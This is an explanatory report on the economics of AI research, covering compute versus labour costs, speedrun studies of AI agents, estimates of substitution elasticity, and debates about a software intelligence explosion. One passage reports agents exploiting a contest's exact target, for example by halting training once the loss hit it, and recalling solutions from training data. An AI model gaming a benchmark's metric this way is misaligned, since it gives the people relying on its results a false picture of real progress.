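The cost of a test includes both compute and the time people spend coming up with the idea, writing the code, starting the runs and working out whether the result is real. In a July 2026 study, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, valued this time at $150 an hour, which matches a junior AI researcher's salary of about $300,000 a year. At $2 per GPU-hour, an hour of that researcher's time costs as much as 75 hours on an H100.

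Whether compute or labour costs more depends on the size of the test. The table assumes each test takes one researcher two weeks (80 hours, or $12,000). The last column shows how much cheaper the whole test would be if AI agents, which write code and run programs on their own, cut the labour cost to $1,200.

| Test | Compute | Compute's share of the cost | Saving from cheaper labour |
|---|---|---|---|
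| One pilot with 1 billion parameters | $170 | 1% | 89% |
| Invented ladder for a 100-billion-parameter model | $52,000 | 81% | 17% |
| Two runs at 1% of GPT-4's compute | $1.6 million | 99% | 0.7% |
| Two runs at 1% of GPT-6 Astra's compute | $26 million | 99.95% | 0.04% |

Large pilots need more people than small ones, but ten engineers working for a month would add only $240,000 to the $26 million. Cheaper labour therefore makes small tests much cheaper but hardly changes the cost of large ones.

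Nobody knows exactly how much labour AI agents save. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff produced eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021–2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, calculated that coding agents had at least doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done, assuming the new code is as good as the old. In a survey by METR (2026), participants thought AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR saw reasons to doubt answers that high.

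### What companies spend on staff

Company accounts show how the two costs compare overall. Epoch AI broke down the spending of three developers, including pay in shares.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Staff | Staff as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | Up to $2.9 billion | At most 41% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 25% |
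| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 28% |

Anthropic's $2.9 billion includes other expenses that Epoch AI couldn't separate from pay. The staff figures also include people who do no research, such as salespeople, so they overstate the labour that goes into testing ideas. But R&D compute includes final training runs, and if we remove those at the rates Denain and Wu estimated, staff make up about 30% of the remaining cost at both Chinese companies.

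Staff accounted for a similar or larger share of the cost of some earlier models. Cottier and colleagues estimated that pay for R&D staff, including equity, made up 29–49% of the cost of developing four models, among them GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Each of those figures covers work on one model, while Epoch AI's cover everything a company did in the period, so the comparison is weak evidence that staff's share has fallen.

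The staff share at Anthropic has probably dropped since 2025. Less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). That leaves at least $5.9 billion, mostly for R&D, compared with $4.1 billion in all of 2025. Staff costs would have had to nearly triple in a year for their share to stay the same.

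### The human price of a 1% improvement

METR tried to measure what it takes to find one good idea, which company accounts can't show. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model as quickly as possible.

METR interviewed two people who had set 25 of the first 82 records. They estimated that six of their records had taken 142 hours of work and cut training time by a total of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the hours behind each record from its code and discussion. The model's estimates were lower than the contributors' own, so METR scaled them up to about 16 hours per 1%, or roughly $2,500.

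Most of those hours went into ideas that failed. One contributor spent three days around Christmas trying about 30 ideas, and the one that worked cut training time by 3.1%. At METR's wage, the 28 hours of work cost $4,200, or about $140 per idea. METR estimates that a technique copied from elsewhere took about 2 hours of work per 1% cut in training time, and that an original one took about eight times as long.

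The $2,500 excludes compute, but the contestants used very little of it. The two contributors each spent $3,000–4,000 on GPUs for all their records, or about $240–320 per record. Their labour was worth about $3,600 per record, so compute made up 6–8% of the total. One of them told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute".

### Six agents with $10,000 each

When AI agents did the work, most of the money went on compute. METR gave agents based on six models up to $10,000 each for GPU time and model usage fees, and up to five days to work. The agents started from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds, and each had access to 32 H100s. Experiments accounted for roughly 70–90% of the cost of most runs.

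Much of the apparent progress disappeared on re-testing, because an agent that tries hundreds of variants and keeps the best will often keep one that scored well by chance. METR ran each apparent improvement at least 40 more times. The gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 vanished, while a gain of about 1.5% remained for Claude Opus 4.8 and about 1% for GPT-5.5.

The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". But GPT-5.5's best idea was a faster way to load the training data, which it found by timing each training step.

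METR summarised each result as an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent does better than the person below that budget and worse above it, because agents usually find a few easy gains and then slow down, while METR assumes that a person can keep finding improvements at $2,500 per 1%.

Opus 4.8 had a horizon of $3,300. After spending that much, it had cut training time by about 1.3%, the same reduction expected from $3,300 of human labour. GPT-5.5's horizon was $2,300, and the two models whose gains vanished had horizons of zero. These figures depend heavily on the assumed price of human work.

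| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The agents always had 32 GPUs available and ran many experiments, and METR cautions that they could probably have reached the same gains with less compute. METR doubts that a more economical setup would have changed the horizons dramatically or led to larger gains.

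The waste does affect how the agents' labour compares with a person's. A 1.5% improvement would cost about $3,750 in human labour. If experiments took 70–90% of a $10,000 budget, the model's fees came to $1,000–3,000. Opus 4.8 may therefore have been cheaper than a person at thinking and coding, but more expensive overall because it ran so many experiments. If we count only the changes the maintainer would accept, the equivalent human labour would cost about $2,250, and the agent's labour no longer looks clearly cheaper.

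### A larger test by Prime Intellect

Newer models have done much better on a related contest, which counts training steps instead of seconds. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, describes 153 runs with 18 models. Prime Intellect, which develops AI models and rents out computing power, gave each agent eight H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. The agents had no internet access. They started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps and knew that a better one existed. The best human entry needed 2,600 steps.

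Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap, while Opus 4.8 closed 39% and GPT-5.5 only 8%. The agents in METR's horizon estimates were therefore well behind the best available a month later.

Prime Intellect doesn't break down the cost. At $2 per GPU-hour, Fable 5's best run used about $3,300 of chip time over 8.7 days. To save compute, Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model, compared them after a day (about $380 of chip time each) and continued only the most promising one, so the published scores show each model's best attempt rather than a typical one.

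Most of the models found similar ideas, but the stronger ones learned more from their experiments. They repeated experiments with borderline results from three random starting points, and ran eight repeats only when the extra certainty seemed worthwhile. They also retested failed ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. Weaker models often dropped an idea after one bad run, and Grok 4.5 twice rejected a useful change because of bugs in its own code.

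Better judgement could also save compute. In 42 runs, the agent discovered that two recipes are easier to compare if both start from the same random values, which let it detect smaller differences with the same compute. Some agents checked an idea with a small simulation before using the GPUs. Kimi K3, for example, used one to find new coefficients for the optimiser. They looked much better in theory, but a training run with them gave a slightly higher loss.

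Prime Intellect was partly testing its own product, Prime Agent, a program that lets models build their own research tools. Kimi K3 reached 2,930 steps with Prime Agent and 2,974 with Moonshot's own software. The 44-step difference could easily be luck, because two runs of the same model with the same software typically differed by about 54 steps after a day. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method.

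### What METR could report about Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest public look at how AI changes research inside a leading company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

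Very little of what METR learned about experiment compute is public. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw data on the training compute used in each area of model development. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including an analysis of bottlenecks, because it could help other developers. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety work and improving capabilities. The assessment appears to have produced no figure for the cost of an experiment.

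*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (Barlark, 2026), an AI-written article, adds that METR specifically saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute. It also quotes an Anthropic researcher who was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". METR's finding and the researcher's statement could both be true if Anthropic can keep buying enough chips.

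Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI too much of the credit. If agents can write the code for more tests, a company has a reason to buy more compute to run them. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Suppose AI makes labour K times as productive and the company buys K times as much R&D compute. The labour then speeds up progress by a factor of K^0.55 and the compute by a factor of K^0.45, so labour gets 55% of the credit and compute gets 45%. Of METR's 80%, 44 percentage points would then be due to AI and 36 to the extra compute.

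Epoch AI's spending figures suggest that compute's share of the credit might be even larger. If companies spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes, labour's exponent at Anthropic would be at most 0.41. AI would then get at most 33% of the credit and compute at least 47%. But Tadepalli's argument assumes that Anthropic could buy more compute without paying a higher price. Anthropic paid a premium for short-term compute in 2026, which would have discouraged it from buying as much as the formula suggests.

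The need for compute to run experiments also limits how much more productive labour can speed up research. Cotra (2026) assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If compute stayed fixed, labour would then have to become four times as productive to double the rate at which better methods arrive. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

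Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). For one week in July, AI-driven work used about 12% of the company's R&D compute (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). If the two figures use the same definition, work led by Claude uses less than half as much compute as the same amount of other work. Perhaps agents mostly run small tests while people run the large ones, but the definitions may differ.

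### From 57 cents to $13 million

A speedrun attempt of 85.56 seconds costs about 57 cents at $24 an hour. One run at 1% of GPT-6 Astra's compute costs about $13 million, or 23 million times as much. In METR's study, GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution. Testing that many at $13 million each would cost $8.5 billion, more than OpenAI's estimated R&D compute spending for all of 2025. A company also could not afford to repeat each promising result 40 times to rule out luck.

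The contests are a better guide to the early stages of testing. METR notes that developers can test some improvements cheaply, such as those in post-training, and can use small pilots in place of large pre-training runs. Experiments made up 70–90% of costs in the contests, but their share is probably higher in a company's larger pilots. If an agent's labour cost $1,000–3,000 on the hypothetical ladder, which uses $52,000 of compute, compute would make up 95–98% of the total.

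Agents may also do better in a contest than they would on a new problem. METR first tried starting them from a record set in November 2024, found that they could remember later solutions from their training data, and left those runs out of its main results. The agents also found tricks that depended on the contest's exact target, such as stopping training the moment the loss reached it, which wouldn't help a company training a real model.

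Some ideas from the speedrun work in much larger models, such as the Muon optimiser, which other developers have since adopted widely. But people invented Muon, and the maintainer thought the agents' adjustments would be "less useful for helping out on other models". Prime Intellect was not strongly convinced that methods from this kind of contest would scale up or be used in real training.

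## Can a laboratory test more ideas now than in 2019?

A leading company can now run far more small tests than in 2019, but probably fewer tests at 1% of the largest model's compute. By rough estimates, OpenAI's R&D compute budget for 2026 would pay for about 1,600 times as many 1-billion-parameter pilots as its 2019 budget did, but only half as many near-frontier experiments. This matters for forecasts of AI progress because AI agents could multiply research labour, but if good ideas need near-frontier tests, there may not be enough compute to test the agents' ideas.

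### Counting near-frontier experiments

Davidson, who works at Forethought, counts the near-frontier experiments a company could run like this:

E = 100 × total compute ÷ compute of the frontier run

The factor is 100 because each experiment uses 1% of the frontier run's compute. A company with 20 times the compute of its largest run could therefore do 2,000 experiments. Total compute includes chips that serve customers, so the table below uses R&D compute instead. R&D compute still includes the final run, which uses as much compute as 100 experiments.

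OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company spent $30 million on computing in 2017, according to a Bloomberg headline in *Major AI Compute Spending and Infrastructure Race*. No total for 2019 seems to be public. If spending on R&D compute grew at a steady rate from $30 million in 2017 to the estimated $5 billion in 2024, it was about $130 million in 2019. The 2026 row assumes that half of OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget goes to R&D, the same share as in 2025.

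| Year | R&D compute | Leading run | One experiment at 1% | Experiments per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $30 million | $0.6 million | $6,000 | 5,000 |
| 2019 | $130 million (interpolated) | $3.4 million | $34,000 | 3,800 |
| 2024 | $5 billion | $390 million (GPT-4.5) | $3.9 million | 1,300 |
| 2026 | $25 billion | $1.3 billion (GPT-6 Astra) | $13 million | 1,900 |

For 2017 and 2019, the cost of the leading run is that of a typical frontier model at cloud prices, based on the trend that Cottier and colleagues found. Using GPT-2 instead, which cost only $43,000, would put the 2019 number at about 300,000.

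The later rows are uncertain too. Estimates of GPT-4.5's cost put the 2024 number between 420 and 3,800, and a threefold error in either direction in the estimate of GPT-6 Astra's compute would put the 2026 number between 640 and 5,800. Counting chips instead of dollars gives about 1,150 for the hardware OpenAI had at the end of 2025. For Anthropic, the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI counts as R&D compute in 2025 would have paid for about 2,000 experiments, each at 1% of the cost of training Claude Opus 4. The figures are consistent with a decline since 2019, but the number may have stayed the same.

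OpenAI can afford far more small tests now than in 2019, however. A pilot test of a model with 1 billion parameters cost about $1,400 in 2019 and costs $170 today. OpenAI's 2019 R&D budget would have paid for about 93,000 of these pilots, and its current budget would pay for nearly 150 million.

### Has the number fallen?

Davidson guessed that the number of near-frontier experiments per company had fallen slightly over the past decade, because companies had enlarged their biggest runs faster than their total compute. He wasn't confident, and thought the biggest runs and total compute might have grown at the same pace. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he thinks the number worldwide has "significantly decreased".

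A company can keep testing the same number of ideas as its models grow if it always spends the same share of its compute on experiments. If it spends half as much on experiments as on the model, and each test uses 0.1% of the model's compute, it can run 500 tests. Each test costs $1,000 for a $1 million model and $100,000 for a $100 million model. The field as a whole could still test fewer ideas, for example if fewer companies can afford a frontier model. Companies also publish less than they used to, so some of them are probably duplicating each other's experiments.

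The number of ideas a laboratory can test may now be rising. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that compute spending is growing 3-fold a year at OpenAI and 4-fold at Anthropic, while the cost of the largest runs has grown about 2.4-fold a year. If R&D's share of spending stays the same, OpenAI could afford about 25% more near-frontier experiments each year and Anthropic about 65% more.

### Can researchers make up for missing compute?

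A company that can't afford more experiments could hire more researchers to choose and design the ones it runs better. Whether this works depends on how easily labour can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution.

Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute. If a company responds by using 10% more compute per employee, the elasticity is 1 and the split of its spending between wages and compute stays the same. If it uses more than that, the elasticity is above 1 and the two inputs are substitutes. If it uses less, the elasticity is below 1 and they are complements. At an elasticity of zero, a company needs the two in a fixed proportion, like taxis and drivers, so more of one is useless without more of the other.

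Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 observations from 2014 to 2024. They assumed that compute and labour combine into research effort like this:

research effort = [γ × compute^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × labour^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity and γ is the weight on compute. If companies choose the cheapest mix for a given amount of research effort, it follows that:

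ln(compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

The elasticity is therefore the slope of a line through the data. Whitfill and Wu took staff numbers from a business database, and wages from company accounts, job adverts and salary websites. They priced compute at cloud rental rates and used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute.

A second model replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments. This number is research compute divided by training compute, times a constant for how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If tests at 1% of training compute are enough, the constant is 100 and the formula matches Davidson's.

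| Input combined with labour | Elasticity | Approximate 95% range | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | 2.58 | 1.3 to 3.9 | Substitutes |
| Near-frontier experiments | −0.10 | −0.9 to 0.7 | Complements |

The ranges are based on the larger of Whitfill and Wu's two standard errors, which allows for errors in the data. A negative elasticity makes no sense in their model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two ranges don't overlap, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

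### Why the two estimates disagree

The results differ because compute became cheaper relative to wages, while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive.

Suppose the price of compute falls by 90% and wages stay the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, a company would use about three times as much compute per employee, so its compute bill per employee would fall by two-thirds. With an elasticity of 2.58, it would use 380 times as much, and the bill would rise 38-fold. As compute became cheaper, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, which is closer to the second case, so the first model treats compute and labour as substitutes.

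By contrast, the price of a near-frontier experiment rose from about $34,000 in 2019 to $3.9 million in 2024, according to the estimates above. If researchers' labour could easily replace such experiments, companies should have shifted their spending towards staff. They spent a growing share on compute instead, so the second model treats experiments and labour as complements.

Whitfill and Wu see advantages in both models. The first uses better data, but if it were correct, allowing for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate. Instead, the estimate changed completely. They got similar results when they left out some of the years or used only DeepMind's data.

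### The missing data on experiments

Neither estimate uses actual data on research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company, in every year, used a third as much compute for research as for training. They took this ratio from a report in The Information on OpenAI's spending in 2024 and call it their coarsest input.

For the second model, the assumption means the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, since research compute is a third of training compute. The elasticity then depends only on how the number of employees varied with prices at a given level of training compute. An estimate near zero means the number of employees hardly varied with prices. Such an estimate is weak evidence that researchers can't replace experiments, because nobody measured how many experiments the companies ran.

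Later estimates suggest that the ratio of one to three is far too low. In Denain and Wu's figures, the rest of R&D compute costs about 9.4 times as much as the final runs at OpenAI, 7.1 times at Z.ai and 3.4 times at MiniMax. Cheryl Wu worked on both studies. OpenAI's "training" spending in The Information's report probably included many experiments.

The method also puts OpenAI's research compute in 2024 at only about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would cost about $18 million at 40% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, but the company reportedly spent at least $1 billion on research compute.

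An error in the ratio affects the elasticity only if it varies from year to year, because a constant error changes only the constant in the equation. According to the rough table above, the ratio of R&D compute to the leading run's compute fell from about 38 in 2019 to 13 in 2024. If the research share fell similarly, research compute grew more slowly than Whitfill and Wu assumed, and their elasticity of 2.58 is too high. They warn that the estimate for near-frontier experiments "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed a lot.

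### Would automated researchers run out of compute?

The dispute about elasticity comes from a larger one about whether AI progress could speed itself up. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems would take over AI research and find methods that produce more numerous and capable AI researchers, so progress would keep accelerating without new chips. The supply of labour would grow enormously while the supply of compute for experiments stayed fixed.

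Forethought uses the same kind of formula as Whitfill and Wu to show that if the elasticity (σ) is below 1, research can only speed up to a limit, however much labour there is. When compute and labour have equal weight, that limit is 2^(σ ÷ (1−σ)) times today's speed.

| Elasticity | Maximum speed with compute fixed |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times today's |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | 100 times |
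| 0.91 | 1,000 times |
| 1 | No limit |

An elasticity of about 0.7, an estimate for American manufacturing, would limit the speed-up to roughly sixfold. The top of Whitfill and Wu's range for near-frontier experiments would give roughly the same limit, while their central estimate would allow no speed-up. An elasticity of 2.58 would impose no limit, although progress could still slow because good ideas become harder to find.

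Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that experiment compute limits AI companies more than the number of researchers does, and that automated researchers would make this worse because they run on the same chips as the experiments. On this view, a company would have no reason to run an AI researcher whose ideas were only as good as a human's.

That argument depends on a guess that companies use about 60% of their compute to serve customers, 30% to train the next model and 10% for experiments. If R&D instead splits the way Denain and Wu estimate for OpenAI, experiments and other research would get about 36% of all compute and final runs only 4%. AI agents may also cost much less than the tests they plan. In METR's speedrun study, model fees came to $1,000–3,000 per agent, far less than a $13 million experiment, so agents compete for chips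 mainly with small tests.

### Davidson's case against a hard limit

Davidson thinks estimates from other industries make compute look like a tighter limit than it is in AI research. Most cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by only about a factor of two, while automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. They also tend to cover short periods. A factory that suddenly gets more workers can't use them well at first, but businesses learn to over many years. Long-run estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital are closer to 1. Davidson expects that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks.

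The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. More capable researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and improve the software that runs them. Davidson therefore finds a maximum speed-up below tenfold implausible and thinks the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1.

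He also replies to the sceptics that if methods become twice as efficient, a company can train a model of the same ability with half the compute, so it can run twice as many experiments on such models. Sceptics can answer that only near-frontier experiments matter, and that better methods don't allow more of them, because each still takes 1% of the compute used for the largest run.

Davidson responds that researchers might learn to extrapolate from smaller fractions of the frontier run. Davidson also argues that if near-frontier experiments were the limit on progress in methods, that progress should have slowed over the past decade as the world's supply of them shrank, but it didn't. This second response is less convincing for individual companies. By the table above, OpenAI's supply of these experiments fell only about fourfold between 2017 and 2024, while its staff grew a lot. The benefits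 of scale-dependent ideas also grew as models did, which may have hidden a slowdown.

Finally, progress in AI needs only one route that avoids the limit. Besides developing new training methods, companies can improve the data or the scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and check its own work).

Davidson still gives only a 10–40% chance that methods will improve at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho takes the sceptical side and expects compute to be a strong constraint. He gives a similar outcome about a 15% chance, so the two disagree much less about the forecast than about the arguments.

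### What fixed compute does to the forecasts

Much of the debate concerns a number called the returns to research effort. If doubling all the research done so far doubles the efficiency of AI methods, the returns are 1. If it quadruples efficiency, they are 2. Once AI systems do all the research, progress accelerates if the returns are above 1 and slows if they are below 1.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI. At those values, progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months if nothing else slowed it.

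Fixed compute could reverse that result even without a hard limit. Suppose the elasticity is exactly 1 and compute has a weight of two-thirds, roughly its share of research spending. Extra labour then has a third of its full effect, so the returns drop to 0.4–0.6 and progress gradually slows.

Ho thinks the original estimates are also too low in one respect, because they assume methods improve threefold a year. His best guess is tenfold, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold. Using tenfold would roughly double the estimated returns, which could bring the estimate for language models back above 1. But he also thinks the estimates attribute gains from larger training runs to research effort, so the true returns could be lower again.

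### Does the frontier have to keep moving?

A near-frontier experiment is expensive because companies keep making their largest models larger. A company with automated researchers could choose a smaller target.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares three imaginary companies that each have 10 million H100-years of compute. The first has 800 researchers and one week to use it, the second has 4,000 researchers and a year, and the third has 200,000 top researchers and 50 years. The third represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. Most readers would expect the first company to achieve far less than the second, so by the same reasoning the third should achieve far more than the second. The article's best guess is that research at the third would go about 20 times as fast as at the second.

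A commenter objected that the first company would have 625,000 H100s per researcher and would not know how to use them. Today's methods suit today's ratio of compute to labour, and a field that had always had so few researchers for its compute would have automated much more of its work. The first company might then do better than readers expect, which would weaken the case for a large speed-up at the third company.

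Davidson objected that near-frontier experiments might be the real constraint. The reply was that automated researchers could aim for a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP, perhaps a thousandth of the size otherwise possible by then. They would give up the equivalent of about four years of progress in methods, but could run many more experiments close to that size.

An experiment at 1% of that target takes 10²³ FLOP and costs about $140,000, so $25 billion would pay for nearly 180,000 of them instead of 1,900. Davidson agreed that this strategy was plausible. It works only if ideas found at 10²⁵ FLOP still help in larger models, or if the smaller model is good enough.

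Another commenter doubted the first condition because many ideas that help small models fail in larger ones. Some ideas do carry over, though. Companies still use the Transformer, which came from earlier research.

Models the size of GPT-2 were too weak for testing ideas such as those about reasoning, but this is less of a problem for models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of GPT-4's training compute. Even the experiments at 1% of 10²⁵ FLOP would use about a third as much compute as training GPT-3 did.

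### Ten times the compute, five times the speed

Douglas guessed that ten times the compute would make the Gemini programme about five times as fast. If speed is proportional to a power of compute, his guess implies an exponent of 0.7 (10^0.7 is about 5), so doubling the compute would make research about 1.6 times as fast. Patel, in *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*, called this an elasticity of 0.5, but he seems to have divided five by ten. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt with an exponent of 0.45 for compute, so ten times the compute would make research only 2.8 times as fast.

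If we assume that ten times as much of both inputs would make research ten times as fast, the guess also implies an exponent of 0.3 for labour. A thousand times as much labour with the same compute would then make research about eight times as fast, compared with 32 times if the two inputs had equal exponents. The lower exponent doesn't impose a hard limit, but each doubling of speed would take about ten times as much labour.

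Douglas gave another reason to think labour wasn't the main constraint. Google had about 180,000 employees, many of them excellent engineers, but had not found a way to put thousands of them to work on Gemini. He thought compute and "taste", meaning the judgement to pick the right experiments, limited the programme more than engineering did. More engineers wouldn't supply that judgement, but better AI researchers might. His figure was an offhand answer about one programme in 2024, before agents could do much of the work, so it is weak evidence about companies today.

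### Experiments that could settle it

Forecasters still relied on assumptions about compute in late 2026. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates progress with experiment compute held constant. Two papers from 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cite Whitfill and Wu when they discuss experiment compute as a possible bottleneck. The second leaves a full account of compute's roles to future research.

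Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, call the evidence on compute mixed. They write that, on the limited data available, a software intelligence explosion isn't possible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier runs. Nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments must grow at that rate.

Ho suggests that researchers test this directly by repeating ablations at larger scales, to find out whether an idea's benefit keeps growing, stays constant or disappears. Epoch AI's researchers have also proposed controlled experiments on how much progress comes from better data, since companies might be able to improve data without many large training runs. Epoch AI lists the rate of progress in post-training as another gap.

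Another proposal is to randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and compare how much they improve a model. For example, 30 junior researchers could work for three months, half with $10,000 of compute each and half with $100,000. Labour would cost about $2.3 million and compute about $1.7 million, so the trial would cost less than a third as much as one near-frontier experiment. If the larger budgets made little difference, compute would look like a weaker constraint, at least for small models. A cheaper version could use METR's agents, giving some of them four GPUs and others 32.

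Finding out whether the results hold at the frontier would cost far more. Testing 20 promising ideas at 1% of GPT-4's compute would take 21 runs, including the baseline, and cost about $6.3 million. At 1% of GPT-6 Astra's compute, the same test would cost about $270 million, which only a few companies could afford.

Those companies' records of past pilots may already contain much of the answer. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring the companies to report how far compute limits their progress. They also ask for data on how companies divide R&D spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI systems that do research. These data would replace the fixed ratio that Whitfill and Wu had to assume.
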